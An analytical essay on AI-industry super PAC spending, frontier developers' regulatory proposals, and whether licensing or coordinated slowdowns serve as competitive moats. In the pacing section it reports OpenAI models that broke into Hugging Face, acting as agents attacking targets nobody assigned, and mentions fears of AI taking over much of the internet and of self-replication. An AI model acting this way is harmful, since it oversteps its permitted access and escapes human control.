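Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 and wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. It backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on federal filings, the network copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist.

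Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047, gave $500,000. In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed found only $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings, though gifts to the nonprofit could account for some of the difference.

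Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, says the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules. AI super PACs denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg (2026) reported on a complaint about the transparency of their spending.

None of the $75 million from the Andreessen Horowitz founders and the Brockmans came directly from a company. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz as individual donations. The distinction means little for those two, because they lead the firm and it asks for the same things in its policy submissions. It matters more for OpenAI, where Brockman is one of several senior executives. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, so they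 may also have wanted access to the White House for reasons unrelated to state AI laws.

Meta uses company money to fund four committees that oppose state AI bills, and Sludge (2026) put the planned total at $65 million. The committees had spent only $1.9 million by June 2026, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, although federal filings can miss spending on state races.

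### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

The opposing network grew around Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. It is linked to three super PACs. Public First is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy PAC is for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC is for Republicans. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation runs the Democratic PAC. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

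Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It prohibited the use of the first gift for election advertisements, although most news coverage assumed the money would pay for them. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, Public First benefited from looking better funded than it was.

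The restriction is weaker than it sounds. A 501(c)(4) may spend money on elections as long as this is not its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half its spending. Anthropic's $40 million for public education therefore lets the group spend up to $40 million of other donors' money on elections, though the practical limit may be lower. Educational and election spending can also be hard to tell apart. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because it did not tell them how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity.

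Dario Amodei and five other Anthropic employees gave a total of $3.15 million directly to the super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei to Public First, according to Transformer's donation records. Most of the other large donors to Public First Action are secret, which Transformer criticised in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

### The Bores primary

The two networks opposed each other directly in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the state assembly member who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $13.2 million supporting him, more than half of what the Public First network had spent on candidates, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action,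 as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gave a higher total of $19 million for all the pro-safety groups that supported Bores. The headline is imprecise about whose money was spent, since OpenAI itself is not among Leading the Future's listed donors and Anthropic's first gift could not lawfully pay for an advertisement supporting Bores.

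Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had been the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's attacks worked. The network also gained little in policy, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too and promised to pursue much the same regulation.

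Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect attacks if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, while Public First Action wanted them to expect support. If Kovacevich is right, the $8.2 million could have been worth spending even though Lasher won. But the signal was mixed, because Bores attracted far more money than a state legislator normally could. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

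### The November results

Both networks spent much less on competitive races after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI and its data centres had become.

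Leading the Future spent about $5 million, its largest sum on a competitive November race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although it had backed some of the losing Republicans. Transformer judged in November that pro-safety groups had done well overall and the industry's groups poorly.

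The AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. White calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That count mostly reflects crypto, which accounted for $170 million of the two industries' combined $250 million (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026).

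The election results are weak evidence of what voters think about frontier AI rules. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, which hurt Republicans regardless of their views on AI and helped the network that had spent two-thirds of its money supporting Democrats. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a poll that Rogelberg cites. Where the donors put their money is better evidence of their motives than whether their candidates won.

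### Motives behind the money

Leading the Future spent only 22 percent of its $37.3 million opposing candidates, all of it against Bores, although critics often describe the network as an effort to defeat candidates who favour regulation. The rest supported candidates, many of them in safe seats, where the money could earn gratitude more easily than it could change the result. The network still wanted weaker or fewer rules, which would help companies avoid costs but would not build a regulatory moat. Meta's self-funded committees also fit cost avoidance.

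The gifts from Andreessen Horowitz's founders show how much money backs the case against regulation, but they are not direct evidence of what frontier developers want, because the firm does not develop frontier models. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports a New York Times count of more than $115.5 million in donations from the firm for all its political causes.

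OpenAI is harder to judge. Its president, Brockman, was funding attacks on a sponsor of the RAISE Act after the company had welcomed the law's final version. OpenAI may not have controlled those gifts, but they helped fund a network that also wanted one national framework. The ceiling explanation fits both the gifts and OpenAI's federal blueprint. The lack of a company donation is weak evidence of neutrality, since federal contractors are barred from making political contributions. In October 2026 Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The lobbying totals for Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are too broad to favour any explanation.

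Cost avoidance cannot explain Anthropic's spending, because its $40 million in gifts went to a group that wants stricter rules for companies like Anthropic. The gifts were about eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Reputation explains them better, particularly while the public believed that Anthropic was paying to elect safety-minded candidates. But a company that cared only about its image could have improved it for much less money.

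In the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the paper, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." The RAISE Act mostly exempts start-ups, so electing its author would have been an expensive and indirect way to burden them. It is more plausible that Anthropic wanted to hinder OpenAI, Google and Meta, which such laws do cover, but its donations don't show whether it wanted an advantage over them or simply feared the technology.

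Part of Anthropic's agenda would hinder particular competitors more directly. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) also called for tighter chip export controls and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both measures would mainly hurt Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models and compete with Anthropic on price. Anthropic justifies the measures on national security grounds, and many officials with no commercial stake agree. Still, these requests fit the moat hypothesis better than Anthropic's support for state safety laws does.

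The employees' donations are slightly better evidence of sincerity. Dozens of Anthropic employees gave to Bores and to Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress, and they may have hoped to benefit their employer. But according to Transformer, OpenAI employees gave the two candidates about $103,000 in total, and Google employees about $154,000. Wiener and Bores had written bills that these donors' employers or their trade associations had fought, so the donors had no obvious commercial reason to give. Some people in the industry evidently support these candidates out of conviction, and Anthropic's donors may well be among them.

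## Requests for government approval of models

Disclosure rules and audits raise a rival's costs, but a requirement to get government approval can keep it out of the market. The moat hypothesis is therefore most plausible when a leading developer asks the government to decide which models companies may release. Sam Altman made such a request for OpenAI in 2023, and Dario Amodei made a related one for Anthropic in 2026. Both companies were at or near the frontier of AI development at the time.

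### Altman's licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also proposed audits by outside experts and safety standards that included tests for abilities such as a model copying itself onto other computers.

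The case for reading this as an attempt to build a moat is strong. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the best model available, two months earlier. Twelve days before the hearing, a leaked memo by a Google researcher had warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, because volunteers were adapting open models very cheaply. A licensing requirement could have created one by letting companies already on the market keep selling while newcomers waited for permission, much as the 2009 tobacco law let Marlboro stay on sale. The agency would also have needed expert advice, and OpenAI employed many of the people who could give it.

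Altman said less about liability. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead of creating an agency, Altman asked whether they could not already sue. His proposal relied on licences rather than courts, as the moat hypothesis predicts, though he was not trying to escape lawsuits.

Altman also told the senators that regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He warned against regulation that imposed costs OpenAI could bear but a smaller company could not. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects whose models fell below a threshold. He said computing power was the easiest way to set that threshold, but he preferred to base it on a model's capabilities.

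Within the next month, OpenAI added detail in comments to the Commerce Department. It suggested requiring a licence for models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. If GPT-4 had been shown to be safe, a start-up could have matched it without a licence, but both the start-up and OpenAI would have needed one to surpass it. This would have protected incumbents much less than a licence to enter the market, though it could still have delayed a well-funded challenger.

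The other large companies did not all agree. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed licensing both the most capable models and the data centres that run them, which would have suited a company that already owned many data centres. Google opposed a new AI agency and preferred to leave regulation to existing sector regulators. IBM's witness at Altman's hearing also argued against a new agency.

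*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, was the most careful argument for licensing from this period. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. The paper proposed safety standards, registration of advanced models, and enforcement that could include requiring a licence to release a model or even to train one. It also acknowledged the main objections, that licensing could concentrate AI development in a few companies and that a regulator dealing with a handful of expert firms would be vulnerable to capture. It suggested that licences could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might be justified later if the risks became severe enough. People trying to hide a barrier to competitors from legislators would be unlikely to describe it so plainly, though the danger remained.

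Altman's earlier record gives some support to the safety-motive explanation. He called for government regulation of superhuman AI in a blog post in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. He was then running the start-up incubator Y Combinator and had no frontier developer to protect.

### OpenAI's retreat

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed roughly what Altman had asked for. Under their framework, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress never passed it, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI pushed for it as Philip Morris had pushed for tobacco regulation.

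In May 2024 Altman told the *All-In* podcast that he was nervous about regulatory overreach. He still wanted an international agency to test the most powerful systems, but suggested that it might cover only models trained on computers costing $10 billion or more. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, although the bill required no licence. In March 2025 it offered the White House a voluntary partnership.

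Altman completed his reversal on 8 May 2025, when he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, its chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a heavy-handed process of prior government approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was loaded, and the EU's AI Act does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Altman did not point this out or defend a lighter form of approval like the one he had proposed two years earlier. Instead, he told the committee he wanted a single federal framework with a light touch.

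The moat hypothesis does not explain this change well. OpenAI faced much stronger competition in 2025 than in 2023, from Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, so a legal barrier should have been more valuable to it. A safety motive does not explain the change well either, because the models had become more capable. Concern for reputation is a better explanation. Calling for an agency in 2023 made OpenAI look responsible and carried little risk, because Congress was unlikely to create one. In 2025 the same request would have annoyed a government that wanted less regulation.

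In June 2026, OpenAI partly returned to its earlier position. Its blueprint proposed compulsory federal evaluations, but officials could not use them to stop a release. The shift again followed the direction of federal policy. Khan notes that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

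Anthropic went further eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted the United States to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical tests and the power to block or reverse releases that threatened public safety.

Amodei had already made the comparison in July 2023, when he testified to the same subcommittee as Altman and said that models, like cars and aeroplanes, should have to pass safety tests before release. Anthropic then spent 2025 supporting transparency laws that did not require such tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created useless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen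 this with its own safety policy, where he thought requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. The hacking abilities of the company's Mythos model had since convinced him that transparency was no longer enough.

In the framework it published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) named four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If F is the number of operations used to train a model, R the developer's annual revenue from AI and D its annual spending on AI research and development, the rules would cover a developer only when

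F > 10²⁵ and (R > $500 million or D > $1 billion).

The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, the price at which SB 1047's two thresholds coincided, reaching it costs about $10 million, which many start-ups could afford. Small companies are therefore exempt almost entirely because of the financial conditions. Anthropic had also made one of these conditions more lenient. Its July 2025 proposal for a transparency law set the revenue threshold at about $100 million, with research or capital spending of about $1 billion as the alternative, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

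The four invented developers below show what these thresholds mean in practice.

| Developer | Anthropic's financial thresholds, 2025 | Anthropic's framework, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $10 million in revenue that fine-tunes an open model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Mid-sized firm with $200 million in revenue, $400 million in research spending and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Exempt | Lighter duties only |
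| Newcomer with no revenue, $1.2 billion in research spending and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties only |
| Firm with $600 million in AI revenue whose largest model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

A company that wanted to burden mid-sized rivals would not have raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The newcomer in the third row supports the moat hypothesis better. It has sold nothing yet, but it would have to pay evaluators, and its first product could be blocked. A company that can spend $1.2 billion a year on research can afford the evaluators, so delay would be the larger burden.

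Covered developers would publish a safety framework and, every six months, a report on their risks. An independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company would review each report and publish its own conclusions. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that officials rate evaluators and, in some cases, assign them at random. Fines would increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue.

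Anthropic was less definite about blocking models, and its options are milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, but under Anthropic's main option, a developer could release a model without waiting for permission. An agency could intervene if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Officials could not act on their own opinion of the risk. Anthropic also suggested that the agency might have to persuade a court before acting, and that developers should be able to appeal quickly.

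A government power of this kind can still protect incumbents, but these limits make it harder to use against a particular newcomer. They would also protect Anthropic from another surprise like June's, when the administration in effect pulled the company's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

The framework differs sharply from Anthropic's requests to California in 2024 because it would let the government block models before they cause any harm and would protect contractors who report concerns. Anthropic kept its old 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, although New York already required a report within 72 hours.

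Neither cost avoidance nor a wish for a ceiling explains these requests. Anthropic opposed federal preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework, and even then wanted states to lose only the functions that Congress took over. Compliance would give a developer no immunity from lawsuits. In terms of the moat condition, G > C + L, Anthropic was offering to raise its own compliance costs (C) and leave its liability (L) unchanged.

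### The call to slow down

In June, Anthropic also wrote that it wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, since its model Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a way to slow AI development while it remained a front-runner.

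Employees of several frontier companies made a more cautious request in July. In an open letter, they asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blog thezvi reproduced the letter, with a count of 1,224 signatures, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for government approval of models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

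His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

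Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging". He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold certain conversations about safety. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), governments would have to permit the conversations but not take part in them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, though their commitments differed. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's offer on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI, posted only "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly, and Parekh counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days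 earlier. Nvidia sells chips to the racing companies, so it has as clear an interest in the matter as they do.

Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training and releases. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

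Dario Amodei's proposal was the most demanding regulation that the head of a leading developer had put forward, and it won little support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". The Senate's September draft had already included a power to block some releases, so that part of his proposal was not new to Congress.

### Sacks's objections and the antitrust waiver

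David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, criticized these plans in September and again in December. He argued that the companies wanted to form a cartel, that government approval would displace product liability, and that any company worried about the pace could slow down on its own. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contains a blunt version of the cartel charge: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

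The word "cartel" is harsh but not absurd, because competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products are restricting something customers want. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. The AI companies would be holding back capabilities to improve safety, which is a much better reason. But the Supreme Court ruled in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) that a group of competitors could not defend a restraint on price competition by arguing that competition would make buildings less safe.

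These cases support Sacks's description of the danger, but they also undermine the claim that the companies were pretending to need a waiver. Researchers had identified the problem years before Amodei's essay. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considered four ways for developers to stop work when a model failed a safety test, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to legally required ones, and listed antitrust law as a particular obstacle. Felstead (2026) raised it again in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic first suggested a coordinated pause.

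On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. They treated Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. The case shows the legal risk the companies were taking, but the complaint gives only the plaintiffs' account.

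How much the exemption covers matters more than whether one is granted. Sharing safety test results does little harm to competition, but a private agreement on release dates or training speed could do a great deal. Companies can also lawfully lobby together for a statute that slows all of them, so they would not need a private agreement to pursue the legislation Amodei outlined in November. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a different structure for safety talks. If safety talks can go ahead without an exemption, a company that insists on a broad one deserves more suspicion.

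The possibility Sacks raised about product liability is real. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a medical device protected its maker from many state lawsuits, because Congress had barred additional state requirements. Similar protection for approved AI models would give their developers something close to the ideal moat, since L would shrink while newcomers still had to get through the approval process. But approval does not always protect the maker. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed lawsuits over the design of an aircraft engine that the FAA had certified. Anthropic's framework rules out immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in the developer's favour. Sacks's objection therefore doesn't apply to the law Anthropic requested in June, though it would apply to a law with such protection, which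 Congress might write.

Sacks's remark that companies can slow down alone is a better test of their sincerity than the other two. Anthropic acted alone on evaluators, and Amodei says that it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. But in September it did not promise to slow its own progress regardless of what competitors did. A respectable reason for this is that if one company stops, the others carry on and the danger hardly falls. But the same reason would appeal to a company that cared only about its market position.

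### What a leader gains from a slower race

Amodei was frank about the commercial side. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A simple calculation shows that it could do better than that. Suppose each new model costs K to develop and has to be replaced after T months, and that the company earns r a month from selling access before it pays for development. Its annual profit is

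π = 12 × (r − K/T).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $1.2 billion a month before development costs (r) and spends $3 billion developing each model (K). If competition forces it to replace its model every four months, it earns $5.4 billion a year after those costs. If every company slows to six months, it earns $8.4 billion. A company that slowed alone would save the same amount on development, but it would end up worse off if it lost enough customers to cut its monthly earnings by more than $250 million. A coordinated slowdown could therefore raise a company's profits even if slowing alone would reduce them.

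This gain comes from softer competition among the leaders, so it does not depend on excluding anyone, and slower companies would share it with faster ones. Whether Anthropic would also strengthen its position against rivals depends on which companies the limit slows. Suppose models improve by 10 points a month on some scale and a competitor is three months, or 30 points, behind. If both companies slow to 5 points a month, the competitor stays 30 points behind, but the leader's head start doubles to six months. If only the leader slows to 5, the competitor catches up in six months.

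A speed limit on the few largest developers would therefore preserve the order among them, giving the leader a moat against the others, but exempt and foreign companies would close the gap. To stay ahead of Chinese developers, Anthropic would need them to slow down too, or to lack the chips to keep up. Amodei called for talks with China and also demanded that the export controls on chips stay in place. The controls have an obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic as well as a national security rationale.

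The timing of these requests is the best evidence that commercial advantage influenced them. Altman asked for licences when OpenAI led, and Anthropic's requests became much stricter as it moved from a distant competitor to a front-runner. But the models grew more dangerous over the same period, so a company sincerely concerned about safety would have become stricter too. Amodei's testimony of July 2023 slightly favours the second explanation, because he was already asking for compulsory tests before release when Anthropic was a small company well behind OpenAI.

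### Critics without Sacks's interests

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want more regulation. Dave Karpf, who has long studied the writings of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. But he noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

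Karpf objected that embedded evaluators would lack the influence of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but an evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has no such backing. Karpf was right about the voluntary version. But in June Anthropic had proposed heavier fines and a power to block models, and in November Amodei asked for a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

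Timothy Noah (2026) took a similar view in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He called Trump foolish for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, made the moat charge explicitly, writing that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat".

Karpf and Noah worried mainly that the companies would write rules too convenient for themselves, which could mean rules that are too weak. This concern is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers to entry. Karpf and Noah imply that legislators should write the rules without deferring to the companies. A legislator could do so and still adopt much of Anthropic's framework.

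### Which rivals the proposals could keep out

Small start-ups are the least likely to be harmed, since the framework exempts them by a wide margin. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance burdens. They may be right if large customers begin to demand the same paperwork from every supplier, though the law would not require it.

An approval rule poses a greater risk to large developers with weaker safety programmes, such as xAI, and Anthropic could gain customers while they caught up. Legislators might consider this disadvantage the purpose of the rule, since a safety standard achieves little if it never puts less careful companies at a disadvantage.

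The proposals could exclude a large open-weight developer more completely. Under the framework, evaluators judge the danger that remains after a company's safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove many of those safeguards. An open model with serious biological or hacking abilities might therefore fail where an equally capable closed one passed. The difference in risk may justify treating them differently, but closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI would still benefit.

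Anthropic's threshold for covering companies could also change, because the proposed agency would review it at least once a year. Anthropic suggested that a test based on capabilities might eventually replace the one based on computing power, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train. This flexibility is sensible if the purpose is safety, but it would also give leading companies a regular opportunity to argue for covering smaller rivals. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by letting officials raise its thresholds but never lower them.

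## What the rules cost large and small developers

A law can keep competitors out of a market even if the dominant companies opposed it. Its effect on competition depends on how much compliance costs, which developers bear that cost, and how customers and investors react.

### A fixed cost and a threshold

If a law cost every developer $5 million a year for staff, tests and auditors, regardless of size, it would take 0.05 percent of revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion and 10 percent from one that brings in $50 million. If both companies normally keep 10 percent of their revenue as profit, the law would take 0.5 percent of the large company's profit and all of the small one's.

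Now suppose the law applies only above $500 million in revenue, as the heaviest duties do in California, New York and Illinois.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| $499 million | 1% | Nothing |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold exempts small companies, but compliance costs jump for a developer that crosses it. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million pays $5 million more for compliance. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar, it needs $25 million in added revenue to cover that cost. It might hold back its growth to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger developer that already pays for compliance.

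The step matters less to a company that is growing quickly. At 10 percent annual growth, revenue would take about six months to rise from $500 million to $525 million. If revenue doubled every year, the same rise would take less than four weeks, and the company would have little reason to slow its growth to avoid the cost.

### Published estimates of compliance costs

Most published estimates are forecasts, and many come from organisations that wanted the law to be stricter or weaker.

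The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, a stricter text than the final Act. The think tank drew on public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and testing organisations, and costs in regulated industries such as carmaking. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and added the costs of outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system (internal procedures for checking that the company follows the rules).

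| Operations used in training | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment rises about 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. But in its own figures the cost is nearly fixed, so it falls hardest on the smallest developer.

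The percentages also depend on an expensive way of building models. The €61 million includes €41 million for a year's staff and about €19 million for hardware bought outright. A small team might instead spend €5 million on staff and rent the computing power for about €1 million. The same compliance work would then add 14 percent to its costs. The Act as passed exempts such a team from most of this work, because the heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ training operations.

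The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Act, published a much larger figure. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also claimed that a small business would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) questioned the think tank's ties to industry.

The researchers whose numbers Mueller had used also objected. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), they explained that their study for the European Commission had estimated a 17 percent compliance cost for high-risk systems. Mueller had apparently applied it to all AI spending. They expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk, which would reduce the €31 billion to roughly €3 billion, and many companies already did some of the required work. Mueller replied, according to ITIF's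 *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), that the dispute depended on how many systems would count as high-risk. The definition is uncertain, so this is a fair point, but it does not justify counting every system. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE has since put the cost of the Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

Mueller's concern about small businesses has more substance. CEPS itself estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The higher set-up cost is 16.5 percent of revenue for a company with €2 million in revenue and 0.003 percent for one with €10 billion. The Act's duties on high-risk systems have no revenue threshold, so the fixed-cost argument is stronger for these systems than for frontier models. But few of the affected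 businesses compete with Google or OpenAI at training models.

The consultancy Encina Advisors predicted that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave because of the state's SB 1047. Its *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) gives no compliance cost for any company. It describes the size of the industry and then cites Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent of the bill, for the claim that start-ups could not be sure they were exempt. Andreessen Horowitz asked, among other things, whether salaries and data would count towards the $100 million threshold, but the final bill counted only the cost of computing power.

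The California Chamber of Commerce's foundation put the study on its website. CalChamber then promoted the findings while leading the coalition against the bill, and repeated an arithmetic mistake. Both describe a rise in capital gains taxes from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is 132 percent. The mistake does not affect the prediction, because the prediction is not based on a calculation.

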